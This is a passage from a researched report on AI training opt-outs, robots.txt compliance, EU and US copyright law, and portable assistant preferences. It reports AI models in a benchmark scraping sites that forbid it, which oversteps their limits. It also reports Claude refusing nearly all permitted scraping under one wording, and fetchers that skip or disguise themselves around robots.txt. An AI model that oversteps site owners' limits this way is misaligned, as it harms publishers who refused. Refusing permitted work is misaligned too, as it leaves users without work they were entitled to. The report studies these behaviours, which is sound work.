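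The European proposal would put a public body in charge. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI, drafted by the German member Axel Voss, which envisages the EU Intellectual Property Office managing opt-outs. The office already registers EU trade marks and designs. An official register could settle whether a particular refusal is in a form that developers must respect, which is a problem for both sides under current EU law. A register would not help the actor, since copyright protects his films but not his face. The resolution does not bind the European Commission, which would have to propose any legislation.

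### California's single deletion request

California has a legally binding registry, but it applies only to data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people who never gave it to them directly. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) on 1 January 2026. With one request, a Californian can tell every registered broker to delete their personal information and stop selling it.

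DROP has to let brokers find a person in their files without giving them new information about that person. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that DROP does this by hashing the details people enter, which converts them into scrambled strings of characters. The same email address always produces the same string, but changing one letter produces a completely different one. Brokers download the hashed list, put their own records into a standard form, hash them in the same way and look for identical strings.

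If a broker finds a match, it must delete everything it holds about that person, except what the law lets it keep. The broker reports one of four results: deleted, exempt, opted out of sale, or not found. The person sees "pending" until the broker reports. "Not found" may mean that the broker has no information about the person, or that it has them listed under an old email address. People can improve the chance of a match by adding more details, including identifiers for their phone, television or car.

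A request also still applies after the first deletion. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here*, a broker that obtains the same information again must delete it in the next cycle, and brokers may not sell new information about anyone who has made a request.

Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August 2026 and must repeat the process at least every 45 days. White reports in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* that 30% of registered brokers began in the first week, when there were 450,000 requests in total. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), more than 550,000 people had signed up by early October, and there were more than 650 brokers. Those people would have had to send more than 350 million requests to contact every broker separately.

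CalPrivacy reported that for 99% of consumers, at least one broker had deleted their information, and for 70%, at least 100 brokers had. It says these results cover the "first three months" after 1 August, but it published them on 6 October, just over two months later. Some results were probably still missing, since status updates can take up to 90 days.

These are good results for such a new system, but they rely on brokers' own reports. Independent audits of deletion logs and status reports become compulsory only in January 2028 and will then take place every three years. The figures also don't measure what share of the information brokers deleted. If 100 of 650 brokers deleted a person's records, the other 550 may have held no records, failed to find a match or claimed an exemption.

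The penalties give brokers a reason to take part. CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers* puts the fine for failing to process requests at $200 per request per day, so a broker that ignored all 550,000 would in theory face $110 million a day. Actual fines have been far smaller. In September a Virginia broker agreed to honour DROP requests and pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. That equals 182 days at the $200 daily rate for late registration.

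DROP affects AI developers only indirectly, because deletion requests go to data brokers. Even a fully honoured request does not recall data that a developer has already bought, and publicly available information, such as public records, can be exempt from deletion. Brokers must state in their registration whether they shared or sold data to developers of generative AI in the past year, so a Californian can see which brokers supply these developers. Some of these statements are wrong. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns brokers that the agency has found inaccurate registrations and that honest mistakes also break the law.

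California could not extend DROP to drawings or voices just by adding AI developers to it. DROP can rely on hashing because brokers file people under exact details such as phone numbers. But two recordings of the same voice would produce unrelated hashes, and so would a drawing and a slightly cropped copy. A registry for works or likenesses needs software that recognises similarity, which would lead to the same errors as in the actor's case.

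### Rival registries and disputed entries

A shared channel is less useful if people have to register in several places. Venable lists several competing systems for AI permissions, including Spawning's and the IETF's, and new ones keep appearing. In July 2026, the company Authentic Interactions (2026) launched the Digital Likeness Directive, a standard for controlling AI recreations of people. According to the announcement, as reposted on Webull, families could also use it to register wishes about a relative who has died. Three companies co-signed the draft, which was open for comment until 30 September.

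Using several registries takes more work than using one, but far less than having none. If one million people each used three registries and 50 developers checked all three, there would be 3 million statements and 150 connections, compared with 50 million messages without any registry. Contradictory entries are a bigger problem. The actor may prohibit the use of his likeness in one registry and forget that he allowed it in another two years earlier. Registries could exchange records and follow his latest verified choice. They could instead use the IETF draft's rule that any refusal overrides permission, but he would then have to find and remove every old refusal before he could license his face.

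Identity checks prevent only some false claims. They can stop a stranger from registering as the actor, which is most of the verification the identity category needs, but they can't show that a verified person drew a particular picture. A rival could register the illustrator's drawings under his own real name and allow training on them. A false refusal usually deprives a developer of one picture, while a false permission exposes an artist to the use she wanted to prevent. A registry could therefore accept refusals readily and ask for proof of ownership before it publishes a permission.

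Under a similar rule in DROP, when the details in a request match several people in a broker's files, the broker stops selling their data but does not delete it. If it has the wrong person, it can start selling the data again, but it may not be able to recover deleted records.

Jointly owned works are harder, because every claim may be true. Four members of a band may own a song together, with three in favour of AI training and one against. Venable notes that the Human Consent Standard does not specify how to handle such works, or characters that a studio owns. The law also varies by country. In the United States, one co-owner can usually grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the others, as long as they share the proceeds, while in the United Kingdom all the co-owners have to agree. A registry could show all four choices and leave the developer to apply the relevant law, but a crawler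 that collects millions of songs needs a single answer. Requiring everyone's permission would provide one, but it would also let any member of the band block the other three.

### Privacy and the work of registering

A central registry also collects sensitive information in one place. Gizmodo warns that the Human Consent Registry requires people to hand a lot of personal data to a third party. A registry can limit this risk, as DROP does, by keeping only hashed details and recording that someone lives in California without keeping the information that proved it. Hashing is not perfect protection. US phone numbers have only ten digits, so a computer can hash every possible number and compare the results with a stolen list. DROP would need further safeguards against that.

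The Human Consent Registry can't hide as much. Developers must be able to read its entries, and an actor who wants licensing offers needs to be findable. If the registry matched faces or voices, it would also need reference samples, which criminals could use to impersonate the people it was meant to protect. It could keep the samples private and let developers submit pictures for checking, but then it would receive the images their users were generating.

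The remaining objection is that people shouldn't have to register at all. A DROP request takes less than ten minutes, yet only 550,000 people, about 1.4% of California's population, had made one by October. Lack of awareness is probably part of the reason, since White reports a survey in which only 20% of consumers had heard of CalPrivacy. An opt-out registry for AI with similar turnout would leave almost everyone opted in by default.

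Bulk registration reduces the work, as ArtStation and Shutterstock showed, and agents or guilds can do the same for performers. It also gives those organisations influence over what their members declare. Venable warns that studios could make broad AI permissions a condition of employment, so "allowed" might reflect a contract that an actor had to accept to get work. For copyrighted works, compulsory registration raises a legal problem because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars countries from making foreign authors register before they can exercise their rights. An EU register could therefore offer authors a convenient way to refuse, but treating every unregistered foreign work as free to use would invite a legal challenge.

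## Do AI companies follow published preferences, and what makes them?

Whether an AI company obeys a published refusal depends heavily on which of its programs encounters it. In tests between 2024 and 2026, the crawlers that large AI developers use to gather training material mostly obeyed robots.txt. The programs that fetch pages to answer a chatbot user's question often did not, and in the latest tests OpenAI's and xAI's programs of this kind never requested the file.

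### How many sites refuse, and who decides

Restrictions on AI crawlers spread quickly in 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) examined the websites behind three large collections of training text. According to a summary of its main result in *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new web protocol, the share of text in those collections covered by such restrictions rose from almost nothing in April 2023 to more than 5% in April 2024, and to more than a quarter for text from the most actively maintained sites.

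Opt-outs from AI training are much less common on ordinary websites. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. The share with an opt-out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Opt-outs were far more common on popular sites, and 31% of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular had one.

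Most of the Czech figure comes from one company, Shoptet, which hosts online shops. In August or September 2026, it added a line to its customers' robots.txt files that allows search but not training. Shop owners can change the setting, but most haven't. Without Shoptet's line, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%. Across the five countries, refusals set by default covered 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while refusals that owners had to switch on covered at most 2.1%. Lawenda calls the result "delegated consent", because the platform has made a choice that the law attributes to the author.

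Few artists refuse AI crawlers, but more may want to. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, three quarters of that group said they would probably use it. The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites, over 78% of which used one of eight hosting services. Only one of the eight let artists edit robots.txt, and only in its paid version. None of its customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a simple button for refusing AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists there had used it.

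### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

Liu and colleagues also tested the crawlers by building two websites whose robots.txt files refused AI crawlers, one by refusing every crawler and the other by listing AI crawlers by name. They recorded visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited uninvited, and seven of them obeyed the file, including those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use to collect training data. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and fetched the pages anyway. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file.

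ChatGPT-User normally fetches pages when someone using ChatGPT asks about them. In November 2024 the researchers triggered such visits themselves, and both ChatGPT's and Meta's built-in fetchers obeyed the file. But of 23 fetchers run by outside companies for apps in ChatGPT's store, only one read the file and followed it, and 20 never requested it.

Crawlers also obey strict rules less often than mild ones, according to evidence cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for AI agents. A crawler may slow down when asked but still fetch the pages it is told to avoid. An overall compliance rate can therefore make refusals look more effective than they are.

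Two years after the ChatGPT test, *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result. Between 15 September and 10 November 2026, the researchers sent questions about their own test pages to the search services that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sell to software developers. Each page address contained a tag that let the researchers link every visit to a service, even if the visitor disguised itself. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt in the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, while OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers never requested it.

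The test sites allowed every crawler, so the tests couldn't show whether a fetcher would ignore a refusal. But a fetcher can't follow a file it hasn't read, and OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker, because a fetcher that requests the file might still ignore a refusal.

| Fetcher | Company's position on robots.txt | Test results |
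|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | May not apply, because a person asked for the page | Obeyed when triggered in November 2024, never requested the file in autumn 2026 |
| Claude-User (Anthropic) | Follows it | Regularly requested the file in autumn 2026 |
| xAI's fetcher | No stated position | Never requested the file in autumn 2026 |
| Meta's assistant | No promise to follow it | Obeyed in November 2024 |

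OpenAI argues that ChatGPT-User works like a browser. A browser doesn't check robots.txt when a man opens the restaurant's menu, and he might see no reason for ChatGPT to check it when he asks for the same menu. The comparison is weaker once ChatGPT has the page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused pages fetched for one user to answer other users' questions, which a browser doesn't do. The man also sees a rewritten version of the page, perhaps without the restaurant's booking button.

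Records from working websites also show that AI bots don't always follow published preferences. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI bots for access, reported on the first half of 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*, about 15% of the AI page-fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached addresses the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had refused them by name.

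TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt fails, and it counts every visit to a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the company's policy. Its low counts for newer fetchers are also hard to interpret. Only 9% of the European sites refused Claude-User, so that fetcher had few chances to ignore a refusal. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* warns that a low count may only mean that the fetcher is little known.

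### When the model makes the decision

AI agents add another point where a refusal can fail, because the model may choose which pages to fetch. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) gave six models a tool that could fetch any address and asked them to scrape the front pages of popular websites. Of these sites, 1,626 prohibited scraping in robots.txt or their terms of service. Five models respected almost none of the prohibitions when given only a plain request, and the sixth, Grok, respected 11%.

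Some models complied more often when told about the rules. With an explicit instruction to comply, Claude held back on 40% of the sites. When the researchers pasted the rules into the request, GPT, Claude and Gemini all held back on more than 70%, but Qwen did so on only 3%. Users who want an answer are unlikely to paste in a site's terms of service first.

The researchers also told the models to ignore the rules. Claude then refused on 99.7% of the sites that prohibited scraping, but also on 98.5% of the 269 that didn't, so the wording of the request probably influenced its refusals more than the sites' wishes did. In a comparison, 180 people complied about as rarely as the models and refused permitted scraping much more often.

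The models ignored robots.txt less often than these numbers suggest. Of the 1,626 sites, 1,024 prohibited scraping only in their terms of service, so a model that followed robots.txt perfectly would still have counted as violating their rules. The models were also early-2026 versions that newer ones have replaced. But the experiment does show that developers can build in compliance more reliably through the software that fetches pages than through the model's judgement. Claude fetched nearly everything when it had a bare tool, whereas Anthropic's own fetcher reads robots.txt automatically.

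### What these tests can't see

A website's records show only direct visits, so they miss developers who get copies of its pages from somebody else. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), an article on contract law, points out that robots.txt likewise restricts only direct scraping. One large source of copies is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, but site owners have to know to refuse it. Among sites that refused AI crawlers by name, Lawenda found that only 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland also refused Common Crawl's. The rest left their pages open to an archive that the developers they refused can download.

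The records also can't show what happens to material a developer collected before the refusal. If the illustrator refuses training today, a model trained last year does not change. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) adds that developers may train later models on text or pictures an earlier model produced, and by then nobody can trace the original author. Answer-time use can also lag behind changes to a page. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots could keep answering from the old copy for between 30 minutes and a day or more.

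A site owner also cannot see how a company uses a page after a permitted fetch. OpenAI says that it does not train on pages collected for ChatGPT's search, but a site that admits its search crawler cannot verify this. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Meta used the same crawler names for training and for its assistant, so the site's records couldn't show which purpose a visit served.

Some visitors don't identify themselves. xAI's fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser and sent a median of six requests per question from more than a thousand networks, most of them apparently outside data centres. Chen and colleagues would have had little chance of recognising it without tagged addresses. An unrelated scraper can also call itself GPTBot and make OpenAI appear responsible for its requests.

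### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Web users tried something similar long before AI training became an issue. Do Not Track, proposed in 2009, was a browser setting that sent every website a request not to track the user. Most websites ignored it. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, every major browser adopted the setting, but no law required websites to honor it.

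Global Privacy Control is just as simple for the user, and the browser also sends it with every request. But in California, a company covered by the state's privacy law must treat it as a valid refusal to have personal data sold or shared. According to *One String to Rule Them All* (2026), the law covers businesses that earn at least $25 million a year, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians a year, or get at least half their revenue from selling Californians' data.

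California's attorney general showed that the signal was binding in 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million in a settlement for ignoring it. The attorneys general of Colorado and Connecticut have since brought cases too, according to Kochar and colleagues. From 2027, every browser must offer Californians such a signal, so they won't need to find and install a special browser or extension, though they will still have to switch the signal on.

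Legal force was the most important difference, but it worked partly because the obligation was clear. "Do not track" left companies room to argue about what tracking was, whereas the California law defines sale and sharing and identifies who has to comply. Regulators can also test compliance easily by opening a shop's website with the signal switched on and watching whether the page still sends data to advertising companies. They have no similarly simple way to check compliance from a finished language model.

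The law also settled whose choice the signal expresses. In 2012, when Microsoft turned on Do Not Track by default in a new version of Internet Explorer, advertising companies objected that a default was not the user's decision. An AI developer could raise the same objection to Shoptet's line in robots.txt.

Global Privacy Control itself does little about AI training. It applies to personal data that a business sells or shares, so it doesn't cover the novelist's books or pages crawled from the open web. It also exempts service providers, which are companies that process data under a contract that forbids them to use it for their own purposes. A shop could therefore keep sending customers' messages to an AI company that runs its chatbot, as long as the contract contained the required limits.

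### How European law gives opt-outs force

European copyright law comes closest to giving a training refusal the legal force that California gave the browser signal. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone, including a commercial AI developer, to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 4(3) removes this permission if the rights holder expressly reserves the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". A developer that copies the work after a valid reservation needs a licence or another exception.

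Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol*, a specification for one opt-out format, says the duty applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. This is meant to stop developers from avoiding the rule by training outside the EU.

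The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the duty. Signatories commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respecting other suitable machine-readable formats. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused when the Code came out, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which doesn't cover copyright. Lawenda notes that the Code explicitly does not count as proof of compliance with copyright law, and that refusals expressed by other appropriate means remain valid. A signatory could therefore follow robots.txt and still infringe the rights of a photographer who had refused in another valid way.

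An official list of formats would reduce that uncertainty. The European Commission asked for views between 1 December 2025 and 23 January 2026. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, it will publish a list of generally agreed formats and review it at least every two years. The list had not been published by October 2026. Meanwhile, IPTC recommends thirteen techniques to publishers, which is a lot of work for a newspaper and probably too much for an illustrator.

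### What courts accept as machine-readable

National laws differ on the form a refusal must take. Germany requires a machine-readable form for works online, and Poland also asks for metadata, meaning descriptive information attached to the content. Slovakia sets no requirement of form, although its courts must read the law in line with the directive. Courts have added their own interpretations:

| Court | Date | What it decided |
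|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam District Court | October 2024 | A robots.txt file that excluded only certain AI crawlers was not enough |
| Budapest Court of Appeal | December 2024 | robots.txt counted as a machine-readable objection |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | A ban in the text of a public web page could be enough |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court | December 2025 | A ban in ordinary language was not enough in 2021 |

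The first three cases were not about AI training. The Dutch case was about a news-monitoring service, and the Hungarian one was about a search engine. The Danish decision is the most generous to authors. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, the court effectively treated a text as machine-readable because it was publicly accessible online.

The Dutch ruling could undermine many existing refusals. Lawenda found that between 20% and 42% of sites that refuse AI crawlers by name list the crawlers of only one company. If other courts follow the Amsterdam court, such a site may have reserved no rights against any other company. The policy token avoids this problem because it doesn't single out companies.

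The Hamburg case is the most important so far for training. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit that assembled the image links used by Stable Diffusion, over one of his pictures. The agency that displayed the picture had banned automated programs from accessing its site "for any purpose". According to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, the court accepted that the ban covered what LAION had done, but held that it was not machine-readable. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* stresses that the court judged the ban by the conditions of 2021. The same wording might count as machine-readable today, since language models can easily interpret it.

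The court also treated the agency's ban as the photographer's own, because the agency had acted under a licence from him. This may help authors who rely on someone else's website. It doesn't settle whether a platform's default counts, because a shop owner may not have known about it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the appeal in September 2026 and will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

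In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for musicians. According to Förster's (2026) summary, the court held that preparing training data could fall under the mining exception, but that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained a copy of them, which the exception did not cover. On this view, songwriters whose lyrics come out of a chatbot can sue even if they never opted out. This was a first-instance ruling, and higher courts may disagree.

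GEMA also dealt with copies on other people's websites. According to the judgment (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), it changed its members' contracts in 2022 so that it could refuse on their behalf, and its 2023 terms required websites that licensed its music to declare a refusal too. A songwriter could therefore have a refusal on sites she didn't control without knowing about robots.txt, but only on sites that had paid for a licence.

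The second case is the first on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. One reason, according to the court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), was that nothing showed Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The illustrator would also find it difficult to prove that a company had trained its AI on their work.

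However, Szpunar sided partly with publishers on AI answers, saying that retrieving and reusing press articles in real time can infringe their rights in some circumstances. The opinion doesn't bind the court, but it could matter a lot if the court agrees, because the crawlers that fetch pages to answer users' questions are the ones that most often ignore robots.txt.

### American law has no equivalent opt-out

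The United States has no law like Article 4(3). Developers there rely mainly on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission and that courts apply case by case. In 2025, two trial judges in San Francisco found that Anthropic's and Meta's training was fair use on the facts before them, while one in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had copied a competitor's legal summaries to build a rival search tool. As of November 2026, courts had not settled whether AI training is fair use.

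A refusal has no formal role in this test. If training on a novel is fair use, the developer may ignore the novelist's objection. Otherwise, the developer needed her permission even if she had said nothing. A robots.txt file can still matter in a dispute about contracts or unauthorised computer access, but *Putting GenAI on Notice* concludes that ignoring the file is not clearly illegal.

### Why complying alone is costly

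Suppose two rival developers each decide whether to train on pages whose owners have refused. The table shows invented profits for each combination of choices:

| | B complies | B ignores refusals |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 7, B earns 12 |
| **A ignores refusals** | A earns 12, B earns 7 | A earns 9, B earns 9 |

If AI company B complies with publishers' refusals, company A earns 12 by ignoring them and 10 by complying. If B ignores them, A earns 9 by ignoring them too and 7 by complying. So A does better by ignoring refusals whatever B does, and the same is true of B. But if both ignore them, each earns 9, less than the 10 each would earn if both complied. The loss could come from publishers who put their pages behind logins once they see that refusals don't work.

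In this example, ignoring refusals always brings in 2 more than complying. Complying is the better choice only when the expected penalty (the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty) exceeds 2. A penalty above 4 is enough if half of all violations are discovered, but it has to exceed 100 if only one in 50 is. Low detection is a serious problem for training, since almost all the evidence is inside the company.

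How much a company gains by ignoring refusals depends on how it uses the pages. So few ordinary sites refuse that a developer training on trillions of words may lose little by leaving them out, which may be part of why the large companies' training crawlers comply. They would lose more by complying if more platforms followed Shoptet, or if news sites and other valuable sources refused together. When a chatbot looks up pages to answer a question, one missing page can be enough to spoil the answer. A user who asks about this morning's council vote may switch to another chatbot if the first one can't open the local newspaper.

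*Law* can change the incentives for every competitor at once, which is why it worked for Global Privacy Control. The European rules have the same advantage in principle, but developers don't yet know which formats they must read, and authors struggle to prove that a developer used their work. The law will probably have more effect on crawling and answer-time use, where a publisher can record visits and compare its articles with a chatbot's answers.

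*Reputation* has had mixed results. *Putting GenAI on Notice* reports that people repeatedly caught the search company Perplexity ignoring robots.txt. Perplexity now says openly that its user-triggered fetcher generally ignores the file. OpenAI's fetcher obeyed the file in 2024 but did not request it in 2026, even though publishers watch OpenAI closely. Anthropic promises to follow the file, so a company can evidently keep a stricter policy and stay competitive. Reputational pressure has little effect when nobody can identify the fetcher.

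With *technical blocking*, a website, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, declines to send the page, so the crawler's cooperation isn't needed. Liu and colleagues found that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites already blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers in October 2024. In September 2026 Cloudflare began blocking training and agent crawlers by default on pages with advertisements, for domains new to its service. Judging by the effect of other defaults, this will probably reach many more sites than the optional button did. Blocking also reduces the disadvantage of complying, because a rival that ignores refusals can't get the page either.

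But blocking is least effective against the worst-behaved crawlers, because a program that gives its real name is much easier to turn away than one that resembles a browser on a home connection. A developer that identifies its crawler honestly may therefore lose pages that a disguised competitor can still fetch. American courts haven't removed this advantage. In August 2026, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove*, a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary order that a retailer had won against a shopping agent whose developer had chosen not to identify it. Site owners also can't block Google's main crawler without disappearing from Google's search results, so for Google they still depend on robots.txt.

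Joint announcements address companies' fear of complying alone. When Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promise to honor the same refusal, each has less reason to fear that the other three will gain from its restraint. The promise doesn't bind xAI, Meta or the Chinese developers, and the four companies face no penalty for breaking it. It covers training but generally not the fetching of pages to answer users' questions, where compliance is worst. Outsiders will find it harder to verify than a promise about crawling, because a company can follow the policy token and still fetch the page.

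## Can people carry their preferences from one AI assistant to another?

A company may gain by ignoring an opt-out from AI training, but it risks losing a customer if its assistant ignores the user's preferences. When the illustrator asks her travel assistant to keep her clients' names private and to check with her before spending money, the company behind it has some reason to honor her requests. But if she then opens a second assistant from another company, it has no record of those requests.

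### How an assistant learns what its user wants

Assistants learn preferences in three ways. The user can state them, in a settings box or in conversation. The assistant can save facts from earlier conversations and load them into later ones, a feature companies call memory. Software can also infer preferences from behaviour, for example by concluding that someone who has turned down three early flights dislikes mornings. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, describes assistants that combine what users have said about themselves with summaries of their past chats.

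Data about a person's preferences usually stays with the company that collected it, partly because each company stores memory in its own way. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep it. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) describes a "context flywheel", in which every conversation and uploaded file improves an assistant's results, better results attract more users, and more users bring more data. If users can't take their data with them, switching to a competitor becomes harder the longer they stay.

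### Copying memory by hand

The large companies now offer a way to switch. To move from ChatGPT to Claude, the illustrator pastes a prompt from Anthropic into ChatGPT, which writes a summary of what it has stored about her. She then pastes the summary into Claude, according to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*. Anthropic offers the import on free and paid plans and also lets people export their memory from Claude, according to its article *Import and export your memory from Claude*.

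Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how people can download their full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and upload it to Gemini, which can take up to a day.

Both methods copy preferences only once, so later changes don't carry over. Hjarni's *Move ChatGPT memory to Claude*, a page from a company that sells a shared notes service, points out that the two memories diverge after the import, and that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. If the illustrator later decides that her assistant may spend up to €50 without asking, she has to tell every assistant she uses. The summary also depends on what the old assistant includes, and she may not notice an omission. Transferring her full chat history avoids that risk but shares everything in it, including whatever she told ChatGPT about her health.

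### The Human Context Protocol

The Human Context Protocol (HCP) would replace separate copies of a user's preferences with one profile that the user controls and many assistants consult. In *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, Shah, South and colleagues base it on three principles: storing preferences in natural language, sharing only selected parts, and strong authentication with revocation.

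People can state their preferences in natural language, such as "trains rather than planes if it takes less than six hours." Language models can read such a sentence, so a protocol doesn't need a separate field for every preference. But natural language can be ambiguous. "Keep my clients' names private" doesn't settle whether an agent may give a client's initials or the name of the client's company.

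Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Human Context Protocol* places an HCP server between the assistant and the software that stores the memories. The server doesn't depend on how either of them works inside, and offers the assistant three tools:

- **Schema definition** lets the assistant find out how the preferences are organised.
- **Preference search** retrieves preferences for the task at hand.
- **Preference update** records a new or changed preference.

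Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), written by a group that met at Stanford in March 2026, adds three components around such a server. An authorisation service checks what each application may read, a "context router" selects only the information the task needs, and a log that nobody can rewrite records each time an application reads or changes the profile.

### One profile, two agents

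Suppose the illustrator has to visit a client in Lyon, and a software travel agent and a health assistant both use her profile. Other projects have already described each of these uses. The Decentralized Identity Foundation has a structured traveller profile called HATPro, and W3C's *Linked Web Storage Use Cases* describes a patient who shares chosen health records with an AI assistant to get a second opinion.

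The travel agent first presents a token, a piece of data proving that she has given it access to the parts of her profile that concern travel. It calls the schema tool to see how the profile is organised, then searches for anything relevant to a trip to Lyon from 3 to 5 March. The authorisation service checks the token, and the router selects the entries and cuts out what the agent doesn't need. The health assistant has a different token and asks what it should know before suggesting a painkiller. They might receive the following:

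| Entry in the profile | What the travel agent receives | What the health assistant receives |
|---|---|---|
| Trains rather than planes if it takes less than six hours | The whole entry | Nothing |
| In Lyon 3–5 March to meet a client, Mme Roche | The city and dates | Nothing |
| Ask me before spending money | The whole entry | The whole entry |
| Severe peanut allergy, carries an adrenaline injector | "No food containing peanuts" | The whole entry |
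| Takes a daily tablet for migraine | Nothing | The whole entry |

During the booking she mentions that she likes quiet carriages, and the travel agent adds this with the update tool. After the trip she revokes the agent's token, so its next search fails. But revocation doesn't erase what the agent has already read, or what it passed to the railway and the hotel. The Global Memory Workshop lists how a withdrawal should spread through connected services as an open question.

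The allergy is the hardest entry to handle. If permissions followed categories, it would count as health information and be withheld from the travel agent, which might then book the user a meal that could kill her. In this design, the router has to identify the one medical fact that matters for travel and select how much of it to reveal. The user's privacy therefore depends on how well the router does this, as well as on her own settings.

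### Proposing terms to the service

Another project, IEEE 7012, gives people a contract to offer companies. The engineers' association IEEE published the standard in January 2026, and its supporters call it MyTerms (IEEE, 2026). On most websites, the company writes the terms and the visitor clicks "accept". Under MyTerms, the visitor chooses one or more standard agreements from a list kept by a neutral, non-commercial body, and the company must accept one of them to make a deal. Both sides, or software acting for them, sign the agreement electronically and keep matching records that either can produce in a dispute.

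The standard's introduction traces the problem to a 1943 complaint by the legal scholar Friedrich Kessler that customers could only submit to companies' standard contracts. Companies needed such contracts to deal with vast numbers of customers, and IEEE argues that the internet can likewise let individuals deal with vast numbers of companies.

MyTerms and HCP could work together. HCP gives the travel agent the illustrator's preference for trains, and a MyTerms agreement could restrict what the agent's operator does with that information. MyTerms avoids much of the ambiguity of natural language because everyone uses the same texts. But the standard doesn't cover negotiating the wording, so people can't add a wish that isn't on the list. Companies don't have to accept the terms either. In May 2026, the organisers of *IEEE 7012/ MyTerms in Practice*, a workshop at the data protection conference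 CPDP, were still hoping to meet potential deployers.

### What people can use today

The projects are at different stages. Shah, South and colleagues (2025) already had a working prototype of HCP when they published *Robust AI Personalization Controls*. Loyal Agents, a joint project of Stanford and the non-profit Consumer Reports, lists open-source demonstration code but has yet to produce the full reference implementation it plans. The start-up Contextually has published a rival protocol, the *Universal Personalization Protocol*, built on ten standard operations.

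A technically skilled person can already build a simple system at home for carrying their preferences between AI apps. In The Next Web's *LLMs remember your code, not your life*, an engineer describes keeping personal notes in plain text files that Claude's web, desktop, phone and programming apps can all read and write. The apps reach the notes through the Model Context Protocol, an open format from Anthropic for connecting AI applications to outside data. Other companies' assistants could in principle use the same notes.

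| Project | What it offers | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory import and export | A one-time copy from one assistant to another | Running product |
| The engineer's notes system | One set of notes for several apps | Open-source code, in daily use by its author |
| Human Context Protocol | A shared profile with selective access | Prototype and demonstration code |
| Universal Personalization Protocol | A standard interface for stored context | Published code |
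| MyTerms | Privacy terms that the person proposes | Published standard, with backers seeking deployers in May |

MyTerms also needs a procedure for software to follow. Curtis (2026) drafted one in *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)*. The draft covers hosting, agreeing, signing and auditing the contracts, but it was due to expire on 21 November.

### Can a model tell what its user would share?

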